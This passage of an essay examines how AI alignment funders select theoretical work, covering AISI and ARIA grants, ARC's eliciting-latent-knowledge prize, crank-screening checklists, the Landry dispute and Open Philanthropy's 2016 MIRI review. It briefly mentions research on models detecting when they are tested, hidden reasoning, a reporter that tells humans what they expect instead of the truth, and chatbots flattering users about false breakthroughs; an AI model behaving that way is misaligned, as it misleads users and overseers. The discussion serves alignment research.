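The first awards suggest the generous reading. The UK AI Security Institute described three of them in detail when it announced them. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will apply the theory of incentives and information to AI systems. One of their topics is "memory design", which relies on a developer being able to choose what an AI system remembers, as economists cannot do with people. The Stanford physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli will study a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, and test at scale whether this property can be used to steer training towards aligned solutions. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

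Physics has no heading of its own among the eleven areas, so the Stanford grant shows that a discipline could be funded without being explicitly invited. Bergemann and Morris are applying tools they already master to a question posed for them, as a problem-setting funder hopes. But all three examples involve people with very strong reputations, so they are little evidence of how unknown theorists fared. Bengio is also one of the project's seven expert advisers, though the institute says it considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards.

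Machine-learning researchers won grants too. The ELLIS Institute (2026) reported two years of funding for five researchers to study whether models can detect when they are being tested. In Canada, the research institute Amii (2026) announced that two of its fellows had received money through the coalition's Canadian partner.

### One director's thesis, or a list of 21 areas

At ARIA, a single programme director sets the problem by writing a thesis about what should be possible, then issues calls for the research it needs. David Dalrymple's thesis for Safeguarded AI was that an AI system should control something critical only if its plan comes with a proof that the risk is acceptably low. A computer would check the proof against a mathematical model of the world and a formal statement of what counts as safe. The programme therefore needed a language for writing such models, machine learning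 to produce the plans and proofs, and real applications to try them on. Category theorists and logicians could bid to work on the language.

This is close to Karnofsky's advice to leave a decision to very few people who understand the subject deeply. A director with a thesis can support very abstract work, such as Vanessa Kosoy's, because the director can see where it fits. In their review of funders, plex says they know little about ARIA but thinks it is doing "a semi-narrow thing reasonably well".

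The weakness of this approach is that theorists depend on the plan staying the same. In late 2025 ARIA dropped a planned £18 million award for the machine-learning part of the programme and decided to broaden the mathematical tools instead. Theory gained from that change but could just as easily lose from a later one. Kosoy's project and several others have closed, but this does not show that ARIA thought the work had failed, since a project can close because its term has ended.

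In 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals on a wider range of topics. *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Staff and technical advisers chose 21 research areas. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and the organisation encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply. Open Philanthropy (2025) was unusually open about its preferences. It put a star beside its favourite areas and a dagger beside those where it would set a high bar, and advised applicants with a choice to avoid the dagger-marked areas.

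Most of the 21 areas called for experiments on language models, such as finding ways to make them misbehave or looking for hidden reasoning. Four had room for theory. Two of these, estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internal workings and studying which solutions training tends to favour, were fairly technical. The other two were conceptual clarity about the risks from powerful AI, where researchers doing deconfusion work could apply, and new moonshots for aligning superintelligence, where those proposing a whole new framework could apply.

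Coefficient Giving can also add subjects its own staff don't know well. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* describes a training placement in which participants may draft a section of a future call, which usually requires a long literature review and opinions from many outsiders. An outside agenda could get onto the next list this way, provided the person drafting the section talks to someone who takes it seriously.

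### Paying for answers with a prize

A funder can also publish a problem and pay only for good answers. In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting an AI system to answer questions truthfully when it has information that the people asking lack.

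ARC's main example was an AI system that guards a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the picture still looks normal, the system may have information about the theft that a person watching the screen lacks. ARC wanted to train an add-on, called a reporter, to answer questions using the system's information. But training might instead produce a reporter that predicts what a human watching the screen would believe. The two kinds of reporter give the same answers in every case that people can check, so both would score equally well in ordinary training.

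ARC judged entries through a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible situation where that method produces the wrong reporter. One early idea was to penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that honest ones are simpler. ARC's counterexample was a system so large and so unlike a human mind that translating its knowledge is more complicated than imitating a human. To win at least $5,000, an entry had to survive every counterexample ARC had already published, but it did not have to solve the problem.

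ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize, and the problem remained open. Still, ARC got dozens of ideas it thought worth paying for, and the whole contest cost less than half as much as an average Alignment Project grant.

Judging by counterexample suits outsiders. A counterexample works equally well against a professor's proposal and a student's, so ARC had little need to consider credentials or track records. Losing entrants also learn exactly what went wrong, unlike applicants rejected at the Alignment Project's first stage.

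Few alignment problems can be judged this way, though. ARC could do it because it had defined success strictly. A method had to work in the worst case, so one plausible failure was enough to rule it out. ARC accepted that such failures might never happen in practice, which meant it could reject a method that would nearly always work. A new definition or a biological analogy has no comparable test. Funders also pay prizes after the work is done, which is fine for a few weeks of thought but doesn't cover a researcher's salary during a year-long project.

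### Frameworks that dispute the question

Under all these schemes, a researcher who thinks the funder has misunderstood the problem has no obvious place to apply. The Alignment Project's two questions, for example, are both about dangerous actions that AI systems might attempt. A theoretical biologist might reply that the greater danger comes from many individually harmless systems that begin to act as one, and that asking what each system attempts is the wrong way to study them. The biologist may be wrong, but a reviewer who scores the proposal on its fit with the listed priorities will not find out. The applicant could rewrite the proposal to suit the call, but might lose the part that made it worth funding.

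plex's complaint that the Alignment Project has no focus area for deconfusion and agent foundations is related. In plex's view, the project's priorities mostly avoid the hard part of alignment, and in places they drift towards work that makes AI more capable or is simply fun for clever people. plex also wanted a focus area for using automated researchers on alignment problems whose answers are hard to verify. This was a judgement of the list, from before the institute announced its awards, and plex thought there were decent odds that the project would prove to be one of the best funders. The institute does not seem to have replied, but it did later publish a full list of its grants, which plex had also asked for.

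The institute's pages partly answer the complaint. By April 2026, UK AISI's *Learning Theory* had a section on inner alignment and agent foundations, which recommends work by Kosoy and by researchers associated with MIRI. One question there is what the right formal language would be for agents that are part of the world they reason about, which counts as deconfusion research. But this is one section, and most of the page's questions are about guarantees for learning algorithms. While theorists who share that approach have somewhere to apply, those who think learning theory is the wrong place to start can apply only through the moonshots entry or the general invitation to send unlisted ideas, and they still have to pass all five criteria.

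A catch-all category like this is useful only if reviewers treat it differently from the listed topics. If the people who wrote the list also judge the moonshots, and look for the same clear objectives and tangible outputs, they will tend to choose proposals that resemble the list. A funder could reserve a fixed share of its budget for proposals that reject its framing, and have people who did not write the call assess them. Reviewers would again have to do the laborious work of judging relevance case by case, but only for a small part of the budget.

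How much of its money a funder should put into set problems depends on what it is unsure about. If it is confident in its problems but lacks people who can solve them, it should put most of the money there. ARIA and the institute's debate researchers were roughly in that position. If it doubts that anyone has yet stated the alignment problem correctly, as many people in agent foundations do, funding a list of problems would commit its money to the problem statements, which are what it trusts least.

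Some critics can avoid this difficulty by restating their objection as a problem the funder recognises. In its complexity questions, the institute asks for impossibility results as well as methods. One question is about finding problems that people would want solved in practice, but where a weak verifier provably cannot guarantee safety by questioning a stronger system. A theorist who thinks this approach is hopeless could apply for funding to prove that. This works only for objections precise enough to state as a theorem, and deconfusion research usually begins well before that point.

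## Telling unusual work from crank work on a first reading

An open fund gets more proposals than it can read carefully, so someone has to decide within minutes which ones deserve more time. Crank work claims a major result but lacks the definitions, arguments or responsiveness to criticism that would let others check it. Original work from another field can look similar at first because it also uses unfamiliar terms, cites papers the reader doesn't know and disagrees with the experts.

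Reviewers rarely write down why they stopped reading something. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center once did so in public, and the author and his main supporter replied at length.

### Christiano's reading of Landry

Forrest Landry argues that nobody can ever make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. Roughly, an AGI that could maintain itself without people would consist of many parts that keep changing. Changes that helped those parts persist would spread, as in evolution, and the conditions that suit machines, such as extreme temperatures and little oxygen, would kill people. No control system could detect and correct enough of these effects to prevent this. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI Safety Camp, promoted the argument on LessWrong and complained that safety researchers dismissed it too quickly. Christiano then read one of Landry's essays and explained why he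 would not read further:

- Landry claimed that people can know with 100% certainty that safe AGI is 100% impossible. Christiano said that almost nobody makes such claims without a very clear argument, and that it would be an exaggeration even about perpetual motion machines.
- Landry called an informal argument a "proof".
- He compared his technique to Galois theory, a branch of algebra, and to Gödel's work on the limits of formal systems, and he also invoked theorems about what computers cannot decide. Christiano knew this mathematics and wanted to see an argument of that type, but thought the theorems served at best as an allegory.
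- One step relied on an "IM triple", a private term that Christiano could not find defined in the essay or by searching.
- The essay did not contain the full argument or point to a place that did.

Christiano also objected to the argument itself. Landry had said that AGI would change its surroundings in ways too complicated to analyse over the long term. Christiano answered that the same is true of having a child, so Landry needed to say what makes AI different. This may be the most useful of his points, because it gave the other side something specific to answer. Ellen answered that machines, unlike children, need physical conditions in which people cannot live. That is a real difference, but it does not show that control must fail.

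Ellen and Landry replied that Gödel would have failed the same test if he had circulated an outline with a confident, surprising conclusion. They are right that strangeness is poor evidence of error. But Gödel published his definitions and proof together, so a sceptical logician could look for the faulty step. Ellen and Landry also left out the conditions of his theorem when they said that no formal system can be both consistent and complete. The theorem covers only systems that meet certain requirements, such as being able to express enough arithmetic, and some simpler systems are both consistent and complete.

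A second reply accused Christiano of a double standard. He had once written that it felt to him as if people should be able to avoid egregious misalignment, and Ellen noted that readers accepted this without asking for a proof. The comparison doesn't support Landry's argument, since Christiano was describing a hunch behind his research and Landry was claiming certainty. But it is a fair complaint about whose ideas get considered, because readers took Christiano's hunch seriously partly because they knew his work, and they might have ignored an equally modest hunch from a stranger.

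Another commenter questioned the second item on the list, arguing that many sensible people say "proof" loosely, so the word is no evidence that someone is a crank. Christiano agreed that researchers often use it for an argument they expect to turn into a proof, but he did not think Landry's essay was such an argument. Nobody in the thread had counted how often sensible people and cranks each use the word.

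Ellen also objected that Christiano had read a single overview of fifteen years of work, though Christiano had already admitted that his reading was light. The objection counts somewhat against his remark that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery", because that is a public verdict on somebody's work, but much less against his decision to stop reading. Reviewers could not screen at all if they had to read everything before stopping, and an author with hundreds of pages can choose which ones to show first.

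Landry added that he had deliberately included the phrase about 100% certainty to expose readers who care more about social signals than about reasoning. An applicant who does this will also put off careful readers, because they have learned to avoid work that overclaims.

Some of the criticism had an effect. Ellen later said that he and Landry now wrote "formal reasoning" instead of "proof". The researcher Anders Sandberg began working with two mathematicians on a mathematical model of part of the argument. One critic, who had read about fifty pages of Landry's articles, found them fairly coherent but far too confident. He expected the work with Sandberg to produce a sound theorem that was only slightly relevant to AI, which a grantmaker would count as progress without much relevance.

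Christiano had good reasons to stop reading, but they could not show that Landry was wrong. According to Ellen's comment under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024), at least one funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, decided differently and gave Landry $170,000.

### Two checklists

Physicists and mathematicians have dealt with letters from amateur theorists for much longer than alignment funders have. *The Crackpot Index* (Baez, 1998) is a half-joking points system for revolutionary claims in physics. Everyone starts at −5. A false statement adds 1 point, a logically inconsistent one adds 3, and sticking to it after careful correction adds 5 more. Each undefined new term adds 10, praising a theory without ever explaining it adds 20, comparing oneself to Galileo adds 40, and claiming a revolutionary theory with no concrete testable predictions adds 50.

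The logician Greg Restall (2003), in *A Crackpot Index*, was pleased that Baez's index gives inconsistency so few points compared with almost everything else. This makes sense for a quick screen, because finding a contradiction takes more careful reading than noticing a comparison with Galileo. But it can produce odd rankings. A deconfusion researcher who opens by mentioning ten years of work done alone (20 points), claims to be at the edge of a paradigm shift (10) and has no testable predictions yet (50) would score 75 after the index's 5-point starting credit. An author who makes ten inconsistent statements and does nothing else on the list would score 25.

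In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008), the computer scientist Aaronson asks how to decide in ten minutes or less whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. He deliberately ignores who wrote the paper and judges only the text. Some of his signs are superficial, such as not using TeX, the standard typesetting system for mathematics. He thought this check would catch at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, though he knew of two important exceptions.

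Most of his other signs require some understanding of the argument. One is that the method would prove too much, as when an argument that a hard problem takes exponential time would also apply to an easier problem that computers solve quickly. Christiano's remark about having a child was a test of this type. Other signs are that the result conflicts with a known impossibility theorem, that a promised proof has become "seems to work" by the conclusion, or that the authors never discuss why earlier attempts failed. Another is that the techniques seem too weak for the problem, which Aaronson found the hardest sign to apply but often decisive.

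Experts can disagree about whether a paper shows a given warning sign. A commenter told Aaronson that a celebrated paper, which gave the first fast and fully reliable test for prime numbers, showed three of Aaronson's ten warning signs because it lacked a new idea, did not build on earlier work and used weak techniques. Aaronson disagreed. He had seen a big new idea in it, a reason why nobody had tried it before, and serious use of earlier number theory. Seeing these took expertise, so a generalist at a foundation might have sided with the commenter.

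Both lists need changes before an alignment funder can use them. Baez was writing about physics and could demand predictions, and Aaronson was writing about mathematics and could demand a proof, but an outside agenda may have neither yet. Several signs also appear in good work by newcomers. The last column below is a judgement, since nobody seems to have measured how common these signs are.

| Sign | Concerns | Would an honest outsider show it? |
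|---|---|---|
| The argument would also prove something false | Content | Seldom |
| Key terms have no definition | Content | Sometimes, but they can supply one when asked |
| There is no testable prediction | Content | Often, in deconfusion research |
| The proposal ignores earlier work on the problem | Content | Often, if they know only their own field's literature |
| It explains standard material at length | Style | Often, because the reader comes from another field |
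| It dwells on practical consequences | Style | Nearly always, because funders ask for a theory of change |
| The author has not used TeX | Style | Often, in biology or philosophy |
| The author has no refereed papers in the area | Status | Nearly always |

The last row comes from *The PrimePages' Crackpot index*, Caldwell's adaptation of Baez's list for a mailing list about prime numbers. It takes 5 points off for each refereed publication in a closely related area of mathematics. That works reasonably well for a specialist mailing list, but a funder that recruits from other disciplines would be penalising the applicants it invited for not having published in its field.

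### What a red flag is worth

Suppose a fund receives 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are valuable. The fund rejects every proposal with a certain red flag, which appears in 70% of the worthless proposals and 10% of the valuable ones.

| | Valuable | Worthless | Total | Share valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Flagged and rejected | 1 | 693 | 694 | 0.14% |
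| Unflagged and kept | 9 | 297 | 306 | 2.9% |

The flag cuts the fund's reading by more than two-thirds and nearly triples the share of valuable proposals among those left to read. But 97% of these are still worthless, and the flag excludes one in ten of the valuable proposals.

That loss may be acceptable. A reviewer finds one valuable proposal for every 34 they read among the unflagged ones, but has to read 694 flagged ones to find one, about twenty times as many. A funder with limited time should therefore start with the unflagged proposals, unless it thinks the valuable work among the flagged ones is about twenty times as valuable as the valuable work among the unflagged ones. Someone who believes in hits-based giving might think so, if the biggest successes tend to look strange. But they would need a reason to believe this about alignment research, and a few famous cases such as Gödel's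 do not provide one.

If the flag is a matter of style or status, it might appear in 40% of valuable outside agendas instead of 10%. The fund would then lose that 40%, and only 2.0% of the outside agendas it kept would be valuable. If the flag appeared in 70% of both groups, it would carry no information, which was the commenter's complaint about the word "proof".

Combining flags helps a reviewer most when the flags are independent. A second independent flag with the same rates as the first would raise the share of valuable proposals among those remaining to 8.3%, but it would also raise the total loss to 19% of the good ones. Flags that share a cause add much less. For example, an author who has never worked with academics may for that reason lack publications, typeset papers badly and cite little earlier work, so these three flags together give a reviewer little more evidence than one.

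### Theories written with chatbots

Since 2025, chatbots have made many of the superficial signs less useful. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025), a guide for new LessWrong users, describes people who believe that they and a chatbot have discovered a new framework for AI alignment, often one involving evolution or recursion. The chatbot infers what kind of conversation the user wants and responds accordingly, so its enthusiasm is no evidence of the idea's quality. LessWrong may also see more of these theories than other sites do because, according to a reply in the discussion thread *Raemon's Shortform*, chatbots consistently tell such people to post there.

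The forum post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) lists signs that someone has wrongly come to believe they made a breakthrough with an LLM's help. The theory often combines elements from several fields, it uses new terminology, and its author has not published peer-reviewed research in the area. A biologist with a serious idea about alignment could show all three signs.

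eggsyntax then recommends three steps. First, the author should give the theory to a different chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations, ask for a critical analysis, and avoid revealing whose work it is. Next, they should state a specific, quantitative hypothesis, publish its predictions in advance and run an experiment. If the idea survives, they should write the shortest and simplest version they can and ask people for feedback.

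Deconfusion research would usually fail the second step. eggsyntax exempts pure mathematics, but a commenter objected that plenty of other science also lacks a new hypothesis or experiment, such as work that explains existing results more simply. The commenter preferred to ask whether the author knows the state of the art and has worked hard to make the idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax mostly agreed, but worried that people who had been fooled would use any exception to avoid the test. The commenter's test is better for a funder, who can talk to applicants and judge whether they are using an exception honestly.

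The use of AI is not a good reason to reject a proposal. eggsyntax said so in 2025, in reply to people who mocked the idea of chatbots doing science, and models have become far more capable since. But competent prose and mathematical typesetting no longer show reviewers that the author has spent much time on the work. Moderators of the EA Forum (2026) report seeing many posts that look like good posts but contain no ideas, or only a few bullet points' worth. In July 2026 the forum began automatically labelling posts according to how much of the text a detector attributes to AI. LessWrong requires authors to put AI-written text in labelled sections. These labels help readers choose what to read, but as one commenter on the EA Forum's policy pointed out, a person can also write up a chatbot's bad reasoning in their own words.

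Twelve research funders around the world also received an average of 57% more applications in 2025 than in 2022, according to Research on Research Institute data reported in Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026). Applications for Europe's Marie Curie fellowships rose by 142%. These are general science funders, and alignment funders have not published a comparable figure.

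Both trends make screening harder. In the earlier example, suppose AI editing cuts the share of worthless proposals with the red flag from 70% to 30%. The fund then has to read 702 unflagged proposals instead of 306, and only 1.3% of them are valuable. If applications also rise by 57%, and all the extra ones are worthless, the fund has to read about 1,100, of which 0.8% are valuable. That would be a serious burden for a small fund such as the new Transformative AI Fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* promises that the fund will always be open to applications and will reply quickly.

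Both applicants and funders now have AI tools for grant proposals. *Addressing a grant evaluation bottleneck in EA with an AI* promotes a tool for applicants who lack "fluency in EA’s specific epistemic language", and reports more than 100 users in its first five days. The tool could help an honest outsider whose proposal reads oddly, but it gives everyone else the same help, including cranks. Manival, an experimental evaluator for funders described in Manifund's *Announcing Manival*, searches the internet, scores factors such as the project leads' expertise and the theory of change, and uses a language model to combine the scores. Because it relies on what it can find online, it will probably favour people with a public record.

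Preprint servers have the same problem on a larger scale. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two new papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls the limit a stopgap. The site received 40,363 papers in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. According to The Insider (2026), submissions in its artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over the same period. The Insider also quotes Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

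A cap on quantity hardly affects an honest outsider, since few theorists finish three papers in a month. Maruccia (2026) reports that in May 2026 arXiv also announced a one-year ban for authors who leave unchecked AI output in a paper, such as a chatbot's offer to make changes. The Insider gives invented references as another example. Any careful author can avoid those mistakes, and a grantmaker can look for them in a few minutes. But according to The Decoder, arXiv's computer science section now also relies on earlier peer review to decide whether to accept review and position papers. A conceptual essay on alignment could easily count as a position paper, so its author might need a journal's approval before posting it there.

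### The dispute over AI Safety Camp

Landry's work also came up in an argument about whether to fund other people's research. In early 2024, AI Safety Camp was running its ninth edition, with 130 participants and 26 projects. It had no money for a tenth, so the organisers asked for at least $28,000 to run a minimal version.

Oliver Habryka, who had assessed the 2023 camp for the LTFF, explained in the discussion why he had recommended against a grant. He had looked directly at the research leads and their teams, and was unexcited about almost all of them. He had considered funding only the ones he liked, but there were too few. He still thought well of the LTFF's grants to earlier camps, but the leads now seemed markedly weaker, so he gave the camp's past results less weight. He did not mention Landry in that explanation.

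Another commenter doubted that Ellen could tell good research from bad, because Ellen kept linking to Landry's writing, which the commenter was 90% sure was crankery. The commenter thought this mattered especially for a camp with many conceptual projects, where experiments could not correct a bad choice.

Ellen's co-organiser replied that she and Ellen each accepted projects independently and that most had come through her. An alumnus who worked at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and had given the camp €5,000 said the edition he attended was excellent even though Ellen had posted similar material then. Four of the six people on the alumnus's team had been through the camp. This is good evidence that the camp had helped some people, but those who had left the field were less likely to join the discussion. Ellen acknowledged that some of the posts he had shared were too unpolished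 and should not have gone up.

The two grounds later overlapped in part. In a later thread, Habryka wrote that Ellen's turn towards these views was the main reason he was not supporting the camp himself, and that he might otherwise have filled its funding gap. He also said he knew several people who had hesitated to take part because of Ellen. The co-organiser replied that Ellen had not accepted any project she would have rejected.

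Habryka's first method seems better for deciding on a grant. An organiser's opinion of one controversial theorist is indirect evidence about the quality of 26 projects, and a funder that can read the project plans has much more direct evidence. The organiser's opinion becomes more relevant if the organiser chooses the projects alone, or if good applicants stay away. In April 2024 the organisers announced a tenth edition.

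### Cheap second checks

A reviewer who sees a red flag can ask the applicant one question before rejecting the proposal. In the earlier example, suppose the fund asks all 694 flagged applicants, and 80% of those with valuable proposals give a good answer but only 5% of the others do. The fund would get about 35 good answers, and roughly 2.3% of them would come from applicants with valuable proposals, a share nearly as high as in the unflagged pile. It would then expect to lose one valuable proposal in fifty instead of one in ten. The 80% and 5% rates are invented, but the fund could estimate its own by asking the same question of some applicants it already knows to be good.

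The question should depend on what the proposal lacks:

- If it relies on private terms, the reviewer can ask for a definition of the most important one, with an example that fits and one that does not.
- If it claims a proof, they can ask for one lemma, meaning a small result that the main argument needs, with its proof written out in full.
- If it claims to explain how AI systems behave, they can ask for one prediction that a rival theory would not make.

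Deconfusion researchers may have no lemma or prediction to offer, but they should be able to describe a case where the old concept gives the wrong answer and theirs gives a better one. The reviewer could also ask any applicant which earlier attempt was closest to theirs and why it failed. An outsider may not know the alignment literature well enough to answer at once, so it's fair to give them a week and a reading list.

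Applicants can now have a chatbot answer these questions. A fifteen-minute call makes that harder, especially if the reviewer changes a detail of the example and asks what happens. A good answer is enough reason to pay an expert to check whether the theory is correct and relevant, but it doesn't establish either.

Landry's argument eventually got a check of this kind. The critic who had read fifty pages asked why an AGI's failures should build up until they killed people, when semiconductor factories detect and correct theirs. Ellen answered that factories depend on human workers, who would leave if the work became too dangerous, and that a self-maintaining AGI would not have this restraint. It would have only its control systems, so the next question is whether those could catch the lethal effects in time. A mathematician could try to answer that in a simple model without reading the 517-page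 book on metaphysics that sets out Landry's philosophy.

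## Commissioning expert review: Open Philanthropy and MIRI, 2016 to 2020

Once a funder decides that a theorist's work deserves serious review, it has to find people qualified to review it. Open Philanthropy tried to do this for MIRI's research in 2016 and published an unusually detailed account of the attempt. MIRI had done technical research full-time only since 2013, mostly outside academia, and few people clearly had the background to judge it. Open Philanthropy was considering a grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers.

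### How the 2016 review worked

MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy asked it to favour work by newer staff, since a grant would pay for more people like them. The funder also wanted to avoid older papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, one of the funder's four technical advisers. The others were the machine-learning researchers Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt.

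Two advisers reviewed each of the four written results. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, especially its relevance to safe AI. Finally, Dewey, the advisers, Holden Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, met for a day to compare impressions.

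Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes forms showing that the two groups of reviewers answered different questions. Outside reviewers assessed whether a paper was new and sound, how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results, and whether it improved understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. The advisers assessed whether it dealt with a real obstacle to safe AI. This let a professor with no opinion about AI risk judge progress, while people who had thought about the risk judged relevance.

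### What the papers were about

The first paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerns programs that replace themselves. For example, an operating system might be allowed to rewrite its own code only after proving that the new version will never overwrite a certain file. The new version must be able to approve its own successor in the same way, so the first program has to trust proofs that a later one will produce. Gödel's work implies that a program cannot simply trust every proof in its own logic. Fallenstein and Kumar used a hierarchy of assumptions, in which a program at one level can trust proofs made at the level below. They built this in HOL, a logic that computers can use to check proofs.

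The other four results concern logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to claims that are definitely true or false but would take too long to work out. For example, nobody knows the 10^100th decimal digit of π. Standard probability theory gives "it is a 7" a probability of either 0 or 1, because the digit is fixed, but a sensible person would say about 1 in 10.

- *Inductive Coherence* gives an algorithm whose probabilities respect logic, so that claims it knows to be mutually exclusive never add up to more than 1.
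- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* gives an algorithm that learns from patterns, even if it has to wait longer and longer to find out whether each prediction was right.
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy, extends the idea of a best estimate to problems that are too hard to compute exactly.
- Logical induction combines the strengths of the first two. MIRI had found that the simplest ways of respecting logic and of learning patterns did not fit together, and trying to reconcile them led to the new result.

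### The findings on relevance and progress

On relevance, the advisers generally did not think solving the problems in MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing risks from AI. Some thought it could help but would be difficult. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, which now looks much more likely than it did in 2016. Open Philanthropy called its overall finding on relevance "particularly tentative", because some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable if done well.

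Both groups mostly found the research progress technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The paper on HOL was the main exception, and *Optimal Predictors* got very mixed reviews. In Open Philanthropy's summary, the advisers considered everything they had reviewed comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more in that time.

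Gregory Lewis, a critic of MIRI on the EA Forum, thought this comparison harsh because the reviewers had seen only a selection of MIRI's work. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, counted ten papers on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016 in the thread under his *MIRI update and fundraising case* (2016). Doubling the estimate to allow for unseen work would give two to six student-years, still modest for an organisation that spent $1.65 million in 2015, though not all of that went on research.

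Open Philanthropy published the reviews of three papers:

| Paper | How hard it would be to get similar results | Promise for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | About 20 people in the world could start at once, and would need well under a year | One adviser said "fairly typical", the other "less promising than usual" |
| *Inductive Coherence* | No estimate | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
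| *Asymptotic Convergence* | One reviewer said a day or two for a graduate student, the other a couple of weeks for an expert, plus a month or two to write up | "Less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance" |

The HOL paper shows why the two questions need separate answers. One adviser called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but was unexcited about it as safety research because they expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb instead of proving theorems. Soares answered that if the ideal version of a method doesn't work, a rough approximation of it probably won't either.

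The two reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* disagreed about its novelty as well as its difficulty. The reviewer who gave the lower estimate of difficulty, a day or two, knew of no other paper on unbounded delays. The other listed nine related works, pointed out that at least two already covered some unbounded delays, and found gaps in the main proof. A funder that had hired only one reviewer could have received either assessment, and the reviewer who seemed to know the literature better gave the higher estimate. Soares said MIRI's own proof had taken less than a week.

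MIRI also had a reason not to judge research by its difficulty. In an email that Soares later published, his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that techniques useful for safe AI would have very simple cores, which would make a reviewer think "Oh I could have thought of that." To Yudkowsky, a hard proof was a sign that MIRI was still confused. This is a fair objection to ranking deconfusion research by difficulty, but many useless ideas are also simple, so a funder needs another measure, such as whether a new definition lets other researchers solve a problem they couldn't solve before.

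Much of the disagreement was about things that no reviewer could have learned from the papers, even one who accepted every theorem. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) shows two main differences. Soares was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he thought basic research had a better chance of changing what kind of advanced AI people would build first.

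### Who should pick the papers

The selection surprised Lewis. Critics already doubted the technical quality of MIRI's work, so he would have sent the papers that academics would rate most highly. Soares replied that he had sent Beckstead what MIRI considered its four most important results of 2015. One was the discovery that the approaches in *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* did not fit together. The reviewers instead got the two papers and mostly judged them separately, although Soares thought neither was very interesting alone.

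MIRI had also submitted a paper, which appeared at a leading AI conference that year, on what it called the grain of truth problem. Soares gave it at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, higher than he gave any paper Open Philanthropy used. Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet the other criteria. The paper used an idea that MIRI researchers had developed with Christiano, so the rule about conflicts of interest may have been one reason.

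Each of Open Philanthropy's criteria was sensible, but together they produced a sample that neither side would have chosen to represent MIRI's research. A funder could let the applicant pick two papers, pick two itself, and ask for a page explaining how the four fit together. If reviewers rate the applicant's picks much higher, the funder also learns how uneven the work is.

### When the applicant predicts bad reviews

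Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them and to say which results should count as informative. Soares gave these probabilities for the outside reviews:

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | One very favourable review |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two unimpressed reviews |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Two unfavourable reviews |
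| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed reviews |

He was broadly right about the last three and wrong about the first. He also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One reviewer then wrote that the validity of the results in *Asymptotic Convergence* could not be established, though the proof could probably be fixed. MIRI agreed that the proof was "a bit lax" and published clarifications.

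MIRI also predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If so, the unfavourable reviews were weak evidence. Suppose a funder starts with a 50% probability that an agenda has made real progress, and expects unfavourable reviews for 80% of agendas that have made progress and 95% of those that have not. An unfavourable review then lowers the probability only to 46%, while a favourable one raises it to 80%.

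The funder should not accept the 80% on the applicant's word. A group that had achieved nothing would also correctly predict bad reviews, so an accurate prediction does not show that the work is good. If the funder thinks reviewers would be unimpressed by only 40% of agendas with real progress, an unimpressed review lowers the probability of real progress from 50% to 30%. The funder has to estimate that share independently, perhaps by sending the same reviewers theoretical work whose value is already clear.

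Soares's most useful prediction was that he would be very surprised if an adviser understood exactly why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, understood *Inductive Coherence*, and still thought the paper had no bearing on the problem. In the published review of that paper, the adviser thought it "very possible" that they had misunderstood the result, so they could not give the verdict that would have surprised Soares.

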